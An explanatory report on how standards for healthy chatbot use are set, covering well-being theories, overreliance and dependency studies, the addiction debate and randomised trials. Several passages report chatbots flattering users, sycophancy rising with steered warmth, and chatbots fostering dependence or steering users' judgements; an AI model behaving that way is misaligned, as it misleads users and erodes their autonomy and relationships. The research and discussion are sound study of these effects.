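# Healthy and Unhealthy Chatbot Interactions: How Standards for Well-Being Are Set for Children, Teenagers and Adults

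## What does it mean to call a chatbot interaction healthy, and why is the question being asked?

A chatbot is an AI system that people talk to by text or voice. To call an interaction with one healthy is to claim that it does the person good, or at least no harm. The question rarely comes up for many everyday uses, such as finding a recipe. But people also talk to chatbots about loneliness, arguments and severe distress, and in those conversations a reply can be accurate and kind but still harm the person if it is repeated often enough. AI companies, clinicians, child-safety groups and lawmakers now want a standard for such conversations, meaning a stated rule or threshold for judging how a chatbot behaves. They have not agreed on what it should measure, or whether one standard can serve children, teenagers and adults.

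### Assistants and companions

A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, answers questions and helps with tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed for ongoing social or emotional interaction. The two differ in the purpose their makers intended, but people do not always use them as intended.

ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, worked from scripted patterns, and its limits were easy to see. Today's chatbots, built on large language models, can hold long, open-ended conversations and adapt to what the user has already told them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's relationships with chatbots often deepen as they disclose more about themselves, as human relationships do. This can happen even with chatbots that aren't labelled companions, and some users have deliberately steered a general assistant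 into a relationship. These attachments can be strong. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support or companionship depend a good deal on how pollsters word the question. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. About half used chatbots. One in ten adults, or more than 25 million people, used them for emotional support or advice, and Pew's full table of uses puts companionship at 4%. Both uses are more common among younger adults. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared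 with 2% and 1% of those 65 and over.

An Elon University survey from May 2026 produced a much higher figure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27% of internet-using US adults as "companion users", but the category is broad. According to Newsday, it includes people who want entertainment, a use that 66% of the group reported, while 32% had discussed their feelings with a chatbot and 20% had used one for loneliness. About 9% of all internet-using adults have therefore discussed their feelings with a chatbot, and about 5% have used one for loneliness. These shares are close to Pew's, so the two surveys probably differ less than their headline figures do.

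A standard that covered only companion apps would miss most of Rainie and Husser's group. Of that group, 54% use ChatGPT most, 27% Gemini, and 1% Character.AI. Yet 31% consider their chatbot a friend, and 38% would feel a personal loss if they could no longer talk to AI, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the Elon University institute that ran the survey.

### Why the question became pressing in 2025

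Deaths and lawsuits brought these attachments to public notice. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, came to experience a Character.AI persona as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. By August 2025 the press was reporting on a suicide that involved ChatGPT, and the worry spread to general assistants. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month. It also promised something much harder to deliver, that a council of outside experts would help OpenAI "define and measure well-being", though the company would remain accountable for its own choices.

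### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life is going for that person, which is broader than health. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person beyond any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. People who talk of functioning well or flourishing have this third account in mind. Some of its defenders appeal to human nature, arguing that the goods on the list develop characteristically human capacities.

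Whether a chat is good for someone can depend on which account of well-being is used. In an invented case, a woman quarrels with her sister and spends two hours that night telling a chatbot about it. The chatbot agrees with her throughout. She goes to bed calmer and does not call her sister that week. If well-being is feeling good, the chat did her good, at least that night. If it is getting what one wants, the answer depends on which want counts, because she got the sympathy she wanted but also wants to reconcile with her sister. If close relationships and an accurate view of oneself are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, the chat probably did her some harm, even if she never regrets it.

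Robert Nozick's experience machine raises the same issue. The machine would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, and many people share the intuition. In the Elon survey, 43% of companion users agreed that AI understands them as a person. If they are wrong, the comfort is worth just as much to a hedonist, but a desire theorist can object that they wanted to be understood and were not. Hedonists can reply that people tend to get more pleasure when they pursue other things for their own sake, so the attachment to "real" understanding may itself be a habit that brings pleasure. It isn't obvious that hedonists are wrong, and the encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing their view because of this one thought experiment.

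Objective lists face a different objection. They can seem élitist, because their defenders seem to tell people that something is good for them even if they neither enjoy it nor want it. One reply is a hybrid view, on which friendship, for example, benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it. Most well-known measures of "flourishing" look like lists of some kind, so anyone who adopts one for chatbots faces the same objection.

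The common view is that a single account of well-being applies to everyone, but some philosophers have argued for one theory for adults and another for children. A company can write separate rules for children and adults without settling this question, because even if friendship and independence are good for everyone in the same way, a ten-year-old is still developing the ability to have them.

### Why engagement and satisfaction are poor substitutes

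A chatbot company can measure engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, and it can ask users whether they liked a reply. No company can measure well-being directly from the data on its servers.

Derek Parfit's addiction case, which philosophers use against simple desire theories of well-being, works almost as well against engagement as a measure of well-being. In the case, a free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. A person who takes it daily satisfies a great many desires and would score very high on engagement, but hardly anyone thinks their life is better for it. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict, but usage logs don't record those desires. Low use is no easier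 to interpret, since someone may leave a chatbot because it was useless or because it helped and they moved on.

Satisfaction comes closer, because it at least concerns what the person felt or wanted, though only at that moment. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, point out that users might prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative replies and the training adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred. If the raters like being agreed with, this method will tend to produce a chatbot that agrees, like the one in the case of the two sisters.

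Surveys support the distinction between liking a chatbot and being comfortable with its effects on oneself. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of US adults who use large language models, in which most expressed generally positive reactions to their own use. But 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. The 39% figure measures intellectual rather than emotional dependence, so it is little help in understanding people who turn to chatbots for comfort. In the other Elon survey, 38% said they would feel a personal loss without AI, but it is hard to tell whether this is healthy, since people would say the same of a good friend and of cigarettes.

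Two surveys of the public do not fill the gap either, because they collected opinions and did not measure effects. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% think they do more to help, and 27% are unsure. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, are more pessimistic, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt and 23% saying they do more to help. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked people about their own lives, few said that chatbots affected their happiness or relationships. Americans seem to worry more about other people's chatbot use than about their own.

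### A reply, a conversation, a pattern over months

Even if the parties agreed on an account of well-being, they would still have to decide whether to apply it to a single reply, a whole conversation or a pattern of use over months. A single reply is the easiest to judge, and most safety testing works at this level. A tester sends a harmful request, such as one for instructions on self-harm, and checks whether the model refuses. A conversation can drift in a harmful direction even if each reply is acceptable. Over months, repetition also matters. One evening of sympathy from a chatbot after a quarrel with a sister is unremarkable, but forty such evenings without a call to her would be worrying. Nguyen and colleagues make the general point that one supportive reply may be appropriate, while repeated replies that only encourage withdrawal from other people may do damage.

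In their own data, signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance on a chatbot for comfort that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, look common or rare depending on whether one counts conversations or messages. They analysed 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. Annotators marked each user message for behaviours relevant to overreliance. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and five conversations contained 60.7% of all the marked messages. A rule triggered by any single sign would therefore flag most of these users, many of them for something as mild as treating the chatbot as if it had experiences of its own. An average over all messages would make the problem look small, and neither method would identify the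 five conversations where most of the marked messages occurred.

Evidence is hardest to get for the longest-term view. Only 63 participants in that study had supplied chat histories with usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less.

### Doing no harm and doing good

Standards also differ in how much they require of a chatbot. A safety minimum requires it to do no serious harm, so it must not explain how to commit suicide, for example. The chatbot that sided with the woman against her sister would pass any ordinary safety test. A positive standard requires a chatbot to leave the user better off. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue for adding a positive standard to the safety minimum, and call safety rules on their own a "floor without ceiling". They draw a comparison with psychology, which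 studied illness for most of the twentieth century and found that measures for diagnosing disorders cannot determine what a good life is. They also object that when developers ban harms one at a time, they have to keep responding to new ones, and sometimes learn of a harm only after it has hurt someone.

Laukkonen and colleagues accept much of the case for stopping at a minimum standard, which is mostly that people can agree on one. People with very different ideas of the good life can agree that a chatbot should not coach someone through suicide, and a tester can check whether it does. To set a positive standard, someone has to choose an account of well-being, or a mixture of accounts, on behalf of a very large number of strangers. The danger is paternalism, where a chatbot nudges its users towards its maker's idea of a good life without telling them. Believing that friendship is good for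 people does not by itself justify pushing them into it.

Laukkonen and colleagues answer that users should set the goal. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to see more of their friends has authorised it to raise the subject, which is different from a company deciding for them. This seems right for an adult who knows what they want. It is less convincing for someone going through a difficult time, who may most need the encouragement and be least likely to ask for it. A child's permission also cannot carry the same weight as an adult's.

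A minimum standard also requires value judgements, because someone has to decide which harms are serious. Instructions for suicide are an easy case. It is harder to classify the case of a lonely person who grows slowly lonelier over a year while talking every evening to a pleasant chatbot. That could count as a serious harm or merely as a failure to do good, and a safety rule that applies only to single replies would miss it.

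## Where does ordinary reliance on a chatbot become unhealthy?

Owen, an invented example, is 50, lives alone and talks to a chatbot for an hour every night. He tells it about his day, calls it a friend and usually goes to bed in a better mood. Most people would want to know more before deciding whether this is bad for him, but they would focus on different things: how much time he spends, how attached he is, whether he sees less of other people, whether he can cope without the chatbot, and whether he still makes up his own mind.

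Unhealthy reliance is easier to identify when people use AI to make decisions than when they use it for comfort. Nguyen and colleagues explain that reliance on AI for decisions becomes overreliance when a person accepts a wrong or harmful answer. This test doesn't work for comfort, which has no wrong answer to check for. If the limit were based on quantity alone, it is hard to see how anyone would decide how much comfort from a chatbot is too much.

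### Time spent

Time is the easiest thing to measure, since a company can count minutes without reading any conversations. A time limit would flag someone who chats until four in the morning and then misses work. It would also flag a programmer who uses a chatbot all day for her job, and it would miss a student who opens the app forty times a day for a minute each.

Frequent use may be a better warning sign than long sessions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent on it. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups, but the study counted only large differences, so there may be a smaller one.

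Some US states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. Owen would never see one, because he uses the app for only an hour a day. Counting his visits would not flag him either, because he opens the app once a day. It may be right not to flag him, but his usage log would look the same whether he spent the hour planning a holiday or begging the chatbot not to leave him.

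### Strength of attachment

Attachment is closer to what worries people about Owen. It matters partly because a company can change or withdraw its product, and the most attached users have the most to lose, as Soulmate's users found. But strong attachment is weak evidence that something has already gone wrong. People become attached enough to their dogs to grieve for them, and hardly anyone thinks they should not have had a dog.

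Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The ratings for attachment had four levels, from none to severe. The paper's examples of mild attachment include a user who enjoys the ritual of a "cup of tea and a chat with the AI", and Owen would probably get the same rating. Attachment is moderate when, for example, a user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional support or values its approval more than theirs. It is severe when the user's identity depends on the chatbot, and some such users cannot tell their own thoughts from its words. The researchers found moderate or severe attachment in 4,150 conversations, about 0.28% of the total.

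A user generally reaches the moderate level of this scale only if strong feelings come with another sign, such as turning away from other people or relying on the chatbot for their sense of self-worth.

### Displacement of other people

How we judge Owen's hour with the chatbot depends on what he used to do with that time. If he watched television, the chatbot hasn't replaced time with another person. But he may have lost something important if he used to phone his brother, even if he enjoys the chatbot more.

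This line identifies the kind of withdrawal alleged in the case of Sewell Setzer. Applied crudely, though, it also flags people who have no relationships for a chatbot to displace, or whose family is the problem. In one conversation studied by Nguyen and colleagues, a woman told a chatbot about a stepfather who violated family boundaries and a mother who gave her little support. The chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, but she replied that she couldn't afford one, so discouraging her from using the chatbot would not have gotten her therapy.

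Displacement is also hard to detect from a chat alone, because Owen has no reason to mention the calls he no longer makes. Even a record of fewer calls would leave the cause uncertain, since people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. Finding out whether chatbot use causes isolation or results from it takes experiments, or at least studies that follow people over time.

### Separating overreliance from harm

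Nguyen and colleagues designed their Taxonomy of Relational Risks to separate how a person relies on a chatbot from how that reliance affects them. They did this partly because no study could test whether overreliance causes harm if harm were part of its definition. The separation also lets researchers study trust and affection without assuming that either is a symptom.

To identify signs of overreliance, researchers started with about 600 papers, kept 44 and drew from them 14 behaviours that an annotator can recognise in a user's messages. They also listed 35 relational harms, meaning bad outcomes that arise within or through the relationship with the chatbot, such as lost confidence, isolation or divorce. They did not count problems that began elsewhere and that the user only mentioned to the chatbot.

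The table shows the 14 behaviours and how often each appeared in the 114 conversations donated by 110 adults. The examples are paraphrases or illustrations.

| Behaviour | Example | Messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sharing private life | Telling it that one's parents have been fighting | 608 | 35 |
| Treating it as a real companion | Telling it that it is a friend and more than an app | 457 | 58 |
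| Trusting its personal advice | Asking whether to end a relationship, because one trusts its judgement | 201 | 22 |
| Depending on it emotionally | Relying on it to calm down when upset | 178 | 16 |
| Deferring to it about feelings | Letting it decide whether one's reaction was justified | 87 | 13 |
| Distress when it breaks role | Complaining that it is acting like a stranger | 42 | 8 |
| Catching its mood | Saying that its words have made one nervous or tearful | 32 | 9 |
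| Fear of losing it | Worrying that an update will change its personality | 27 | 2 |
| Making it part of one's identity | Saying that it has become part of who one is | 26 | 3 |
| Hurt after a conflict with it | Saying that one feels rejected by it | 24 | 6 |
| Claiming that it is unique | Saying that nobody else understands | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Saying that talking to it eases loneliness | 7 | 4 |
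| Needing others less | Saying that one no longer wants to talk to friends | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | Trying to stop and coming back anyway | 1 | 1 |

The two mildest behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a companion, make up 62% of all the marks and account for much of the 63.2% of conversations that contained at least one behaviour. Owen does both every night, so his chats would count towards the 63.2%. The last row and the rows on uniqueness and needing others less come closest to what most people would call compulsive or exclusive reliance, and together make up 1.3% of the marks. Nguyen and colleagues do not treat any single behaviour as proof of a problem. They think treating a chatbot as a companion, for instance, is more informative when it recurs alongside dependence, deference or distress.

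Annotators saw harm in only 12 conversations, or 10.5%, so at least 60 of the 72 conversations with overreliance behaviours had no observable harm.

The 12 cases have little in common. In one, a woman told her chatbot that she had nothing left to live for. In another, a short chat became tense over a clash of humour, and the user turned down the chatbot's offer of friendship. The harms also include a user feeling bad after a chat made her realise she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests. A strict hedonist could call that a small harm, at least if nothing good came of it. On most other views of well-being, the chat may have been good for her.

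The separation between behaviours and harms is also less clean than intended. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which account for 24 of the 117 marks. Emotional dependence, one of the 14 behaviours, coincided with a harm 25 times, and in 11 of those cases the harm was dependency. This finding is nearly circular, because the behaviour and the harm are almost the same thing.

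The annotators agreed fairly well. Three to five of the paper's authors marked each conversation independently before comparing their answers. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the median was 0.73 for the overreliance behaviours and 0.78 for the harms that appeared at least once. Agreement was lowest for compulsive return, at 0.53. This is a concern because compulsion is central to the definition of overreliance, but the behaviour was so rare that the figure is weak evidence of how reliably annotators can identify it.

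The sample is a bigger problem than the marking. The donors were all English-speaking adults on two companion apps, and people who donate their chats may differ from people who keep them private. Of the 303 users recruited in an earlier survey, 167 agreed to donate. Thirteen of the 35 harms, including depression and isolation, never appeared in the chats, but users may have experienced them without typing about them. Neither 63.2% nor 10.5% is an estimate for chatbot users in general, and the study cannot show that overreliance caused any of the harm. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the study's two supervising authors, also sits on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, an advisory group the company set up in October 2025.

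### Coping without the chatbot

Sharma and colleagues judge dependency by what happens when the chatbot is unavailable. If the user functions normally, they give instructions to record no dependency, however heavy the use. They explicitly exclude long conversations, heavy use for technical tasks, affectionate language and calling the chatbot a friend. They also exclude extended emotional conversations if the user still has other support and copes with daily life.

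Mild dependency begins with habitual checking or feeling uneasy doing things alone. At the moderate level, the user struggles to function without the chatbot and becomes distressed when it is unavailable. At the severe level, they cannot function without it. In one cluster of severe cases, users asked the chatbot about nearly every step of their day, including "should I shower or eat first".

The researchers found moderate or severe dependency in 3,850 conversations, about 0.26% of the sample. They estimate that roughly a quarter of these involved users whose other support had collapsed, while most involved users who had some human support but felt that it left gaps. The rate is far below the 63.2% in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but the two figures measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues counted users of companion apps who showed any of 14 behaviours, many of them mild, whereas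 the lower figure comes from conversations with a general assistant, which people often use for coding, and requires signs that someone is struggling to manage without it.

The rate is also less exact than it looks. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale one level can separate a mild case, which the total leaves out, from a moderate one. Some of the researchers' examples are also hard to reconcile with their rule. One describes a person with chronic anxiety who talks to the chatbot three or four times a week but also has a therapist and a supportive partner. During an outage, this person texts the partner or does breathing exercises, which takes longer but works. The researchers rate this as moderate dependency in their instructions, but a strict reading of the rule would make it mild at most.

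Of the five lines, this one is the least likely to count a harmless habit as unhealthy. If the service goes down one evening and Owen grumbles, reads a book and falls asleep, he has little or no dependency. If he lies awake in a panic and cannot face work, he has a problem, even though he chatted for the same hour every night in both cases. But someone who is never without the chatbot may not discover that they depend on it. Impairment can also occur when reliance is healthy, as with a man who cannot drive without his glasses. Owen's reliance seems unhealthy if it has taken away an ability he used to have or kept him from developing one, and a single conversation rarely shows that.

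### Loss of independent judgement

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. They treated dependency and attachment as conditions that may make disempowerment more likely. Because a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment.

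Severe potential of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some of these conversations, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner or a date, sent them and came back for the next message. A few later regretted sending the messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

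This line covers a problem that the other four can miss. Suppose Owen starts asking the chatbot how to answer his manager, then whether to visit his sister, then whether he is a good brother, and accepts each answer without much thought. He might be no lonelier than before and cope well during an outage, but he would be handing over decisions he ought to make himself.

If applied carelessly, this standard would flag everyone who takes advice. People defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not a problem in itself. They also do not count every lost skill as a problem, since someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to live by their values. In their instructions, they treat pushing back against the chatbot as a healthy sign. That seems sensible, although a user may also agree with advice because it is good.

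Users may not notice the problem. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had apparently acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of this often included regret. The paper gives no separate ratings for dependency, and people who rate chats may not be typical users. Still, approval seems to be a poor guide to whether someone's judgement is intact, and a company that trained its chatbot on these ratings could make the problem worse.

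### Questionnaires borrowed from addiction research

Researchers also use questionnaires to find out whether people depend on chatbots. Many of these adapt ideas from addiction research and ask, for example, whether a person feels anxious when they cannot use the technology.

Milton and colleagues gave items from several of these questionnaires to their young adults. The 74 who called themselves dependent scored higher than the others on some items, but on average they still disagreed with the statements about dependence. Their median answer was 2 on a four-point scale for "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and 1, the lowest score, on a five-point scale for a statement that they were emotionally dependent.

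Participants described their dependence mostly in terms of work, study and decisions. They said they turned to the chatbot first for almost everything, used it to save effort, and delegated their learning and choices to it. Some felt that their abilities were fading. One programmer reported spending more time reviewing code than writing it, and starting to lose the skill of writing it. Another participant felt almost helpless when tackling a new problem without a chatbot.

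Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not match what young adults mean by dependence. That seems right, but this mismatch does not show that the questionnaires fail to detect emotional dependence. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so most may not have had much emotional dependence to detect. Some may also have thought they depended on chatbots but not too much, as one might say of a car. The study describes how people in their early twenties who use general assistants see themselves, so applying it directly to Owen would be a mistake.

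The same confusion appears across the research literature. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that they often used "addiction", "dependence" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One 2025 study treated AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another that year said that dependence generally falls short of addiction. The studies' questions often did not measure what their definitions described. Most of the studies were surveys taken at a single point in time, and 20 of the 37 used college or university students, so they are weak evidence about causes or about older adults.

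Cut-off scores also make it difficult to identify unhealthy reliance. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* sets its "high" band at the top quarter of scores, so about a quarter of the researchers in the original sample would have scored high even if none of them had a problem. The paper states that a high score does not indicate clinical addiction, though the word "addiction" in the title can lead people to think it does.

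### The dispute over the word "addiction"

The case for calling some chatbot use an addiction starts with gambling, because psychiatrists already accept that people can become addicted to an activity. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains that both main diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, while the American DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Neither manual includes chatbot addiction, but supporters can reply that the manuals did not always include gambling disorder either. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* describes the addiction as compulsive use with reduced control, psychological withdrawal and impaired functioning.

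Critics of the term "addiction" say researchers have not shown enough evidence of impairment to justify it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), by Shen, Huang and colleagues, acknowledges this objection but uses the term. Milton and colleagues add that applying the symptoms of substance use to chatbot use risks classifying ordinary behaviour as a disorder. Someone who thinks about a friend all day, wants to see more of them and is miserable when they leave would meet several of the criteria.

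Withdrawal is an especially doubtful symptom of chatbot addiction, because people who are distressed when a company shuts down a chatbot they relied on may be grieving. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that such distress may be an expected response to losing a source of support, and may also be a consumer protection issue. Whether the distress is grief or addiction affects who has to act, since addiction needs treatment, whereas the company may owe grieving customers some notice of the shutdown. The paper allows that compulsive use could also develop, so a user might be grieving, addicted or both.

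Shen and colleagues reply that it is useful to distinguish escapist role-play, pseudo-social companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users pursue one question after another, because different patterns may need different kinds of help. That is a good reason to distinguish the patterns, but it doesn't depend on calling them addictions. The word "addiction" can also do harm if it discourages people from admitting that they want to cut down.

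On the present evidence, "addiction" is too strong a word for most of what these studies measure, but it is worth keeping the idea that a person can try to stop and fail. Suppose Owen decides to give up the chatbot for a month because he would rather spend the hour asleep, but he opens it again every night. He still phones his brother, does his job and makes his own decisions, so he might pass all five tests. Yet he is failing to do what he decided to do, which is a problem on any view that gives weight to what people want for their lives as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues found one message reporting this kind of struggle in their 114 conversations. The struggle may be rare, or people may seldom tell the chatbot about it.

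## What does chatbot use do to adults' well-being?

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Assigning chatbots at random spreads lonely people fairly evenly across the groups, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot. The trials with adults have mostly been short, from a few days to six weeks, and most of the average effects are small. It also matters what each trial compared, because some compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while the largest compared different versions of a chatbot with each other.

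### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the larger trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers asked 981 adults, whose average age was 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

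The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of conversation and a type of topic. The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice, or in a more expressive voice that the researchers had set up to be emotionally engaging. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

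The randomised groups ended up with very similar scores. People who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a four-point loneliness scale than people who typed. That is about a twentieth of the standard deviation at the start, a measure of how much people typically differ, which was 0.77. People assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness than people who could choose any topic, but 0.06 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. It seems unlikely that anyone would notice differences this small in their own life.

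Even these small differences are a little uncertain, because the researchers adjusted them for the time each person spent chatting. The form of the chatbot affected that time: people with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bring back the bias that randomisation removes.

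More worryingly, people who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The regression coefficient was largest for emotional dependence, at 0.10, and smallest for loneliness, at 0.03. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more for that reason, and adjusting for their starting score would not correct for this. So the finding could mean that chatting for longer makes people lonelier, or the reverse.

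The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, less than half of Owen's nightly hour. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, either. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample during the month, and so did time with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

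### Whom people would rather confide in

One result from this trial avoids some of these problems. At the beginning and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather turn to a person or an AI with a personal problem (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*). Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

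The impersonal group went through the same holidays and used the same chatbot, and participants were assigned to groups at random, so it is fairly likely that the personal conversations caused the shift. Shi and colleagues call the process path dependence. People who have a good experience of support from a chatbot are more likely to choose one next time, which gives them fewer chances to find out how well a friend would have done.

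Shi and colleagues' argument that people stumble into this through routine use is less secure. The researchers gave the personal group a personal topic every day, so that group did not stumble into it. The group that was free to choose its topics is a better test, and it also shifted, though less. The researchers also describe the conversations as having no special emotional design, which is not quite right, because some participants used a chatbot with an engaging voice.

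People's stated preferences may not match what they do. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations with a chatbot reduced time with other people among those who had already socialised little, but they reported no such drop for the personal-conversation group as a whole. It is also unclear how harmful a shift in stated preference is. A person who has learned to take small worries to a chatbot and large ones to a friend would probably state a different preference than before, and might be no worse off.

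A shorter trial at Google DeepMind had a similar finding about repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version knew nothing about the user, one remembered earlier sessions, and one had a summary of the user's answers to a survey. People grew closer to the chatbot mainly through repeated use, whichever version they had, although the researchers had expected personalisation to matter. Seeking advice from the chatbot could also change how willing people said they were to seek it from other people. Because everyone chatted every day, the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of people thinking about their relationships for five days.

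### Turning friendliness up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of making a chatbot behave more or less like a friend. A highly "relationship-seeking" chatbot, as they called it, jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

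The researchers controlled the trait by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each with a friendly and a formal reply to the same message, to find another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made formal replies more likely. The steered model used *h + λv*, where *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The trial had five doses, from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the warmest).

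Users can talk a chatbot out of instructions to be warm or cold, so the researchers steered the model instead. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that had only been given instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of doses, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. The trial's results therefore can't be used to separate any effect of warmth from that of flattery.

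In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier sessions or didn't. About nine in ten finished. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

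After a month, the average effects of chatbot warmth on emotional and social health were close to zero. The emotional health score combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health score combined questionnaires on loneliness and social connection. People with the warmer versions differed from people with the colder ones by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average effect of warmth unlikely, at least within a month. Both groups used a chatbot, so the results do not show that chatbots have no effect.

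The topic mattered slightly more. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who argued about policy. That may be because arguing about policy helped. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was better off and the emotional group was about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of more beneficial ones. This suggestion is tentative because participants were not randomly assigned to have one session or a month of them.

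### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play a game more even as he enjoys it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern in ordinary chatbot users.

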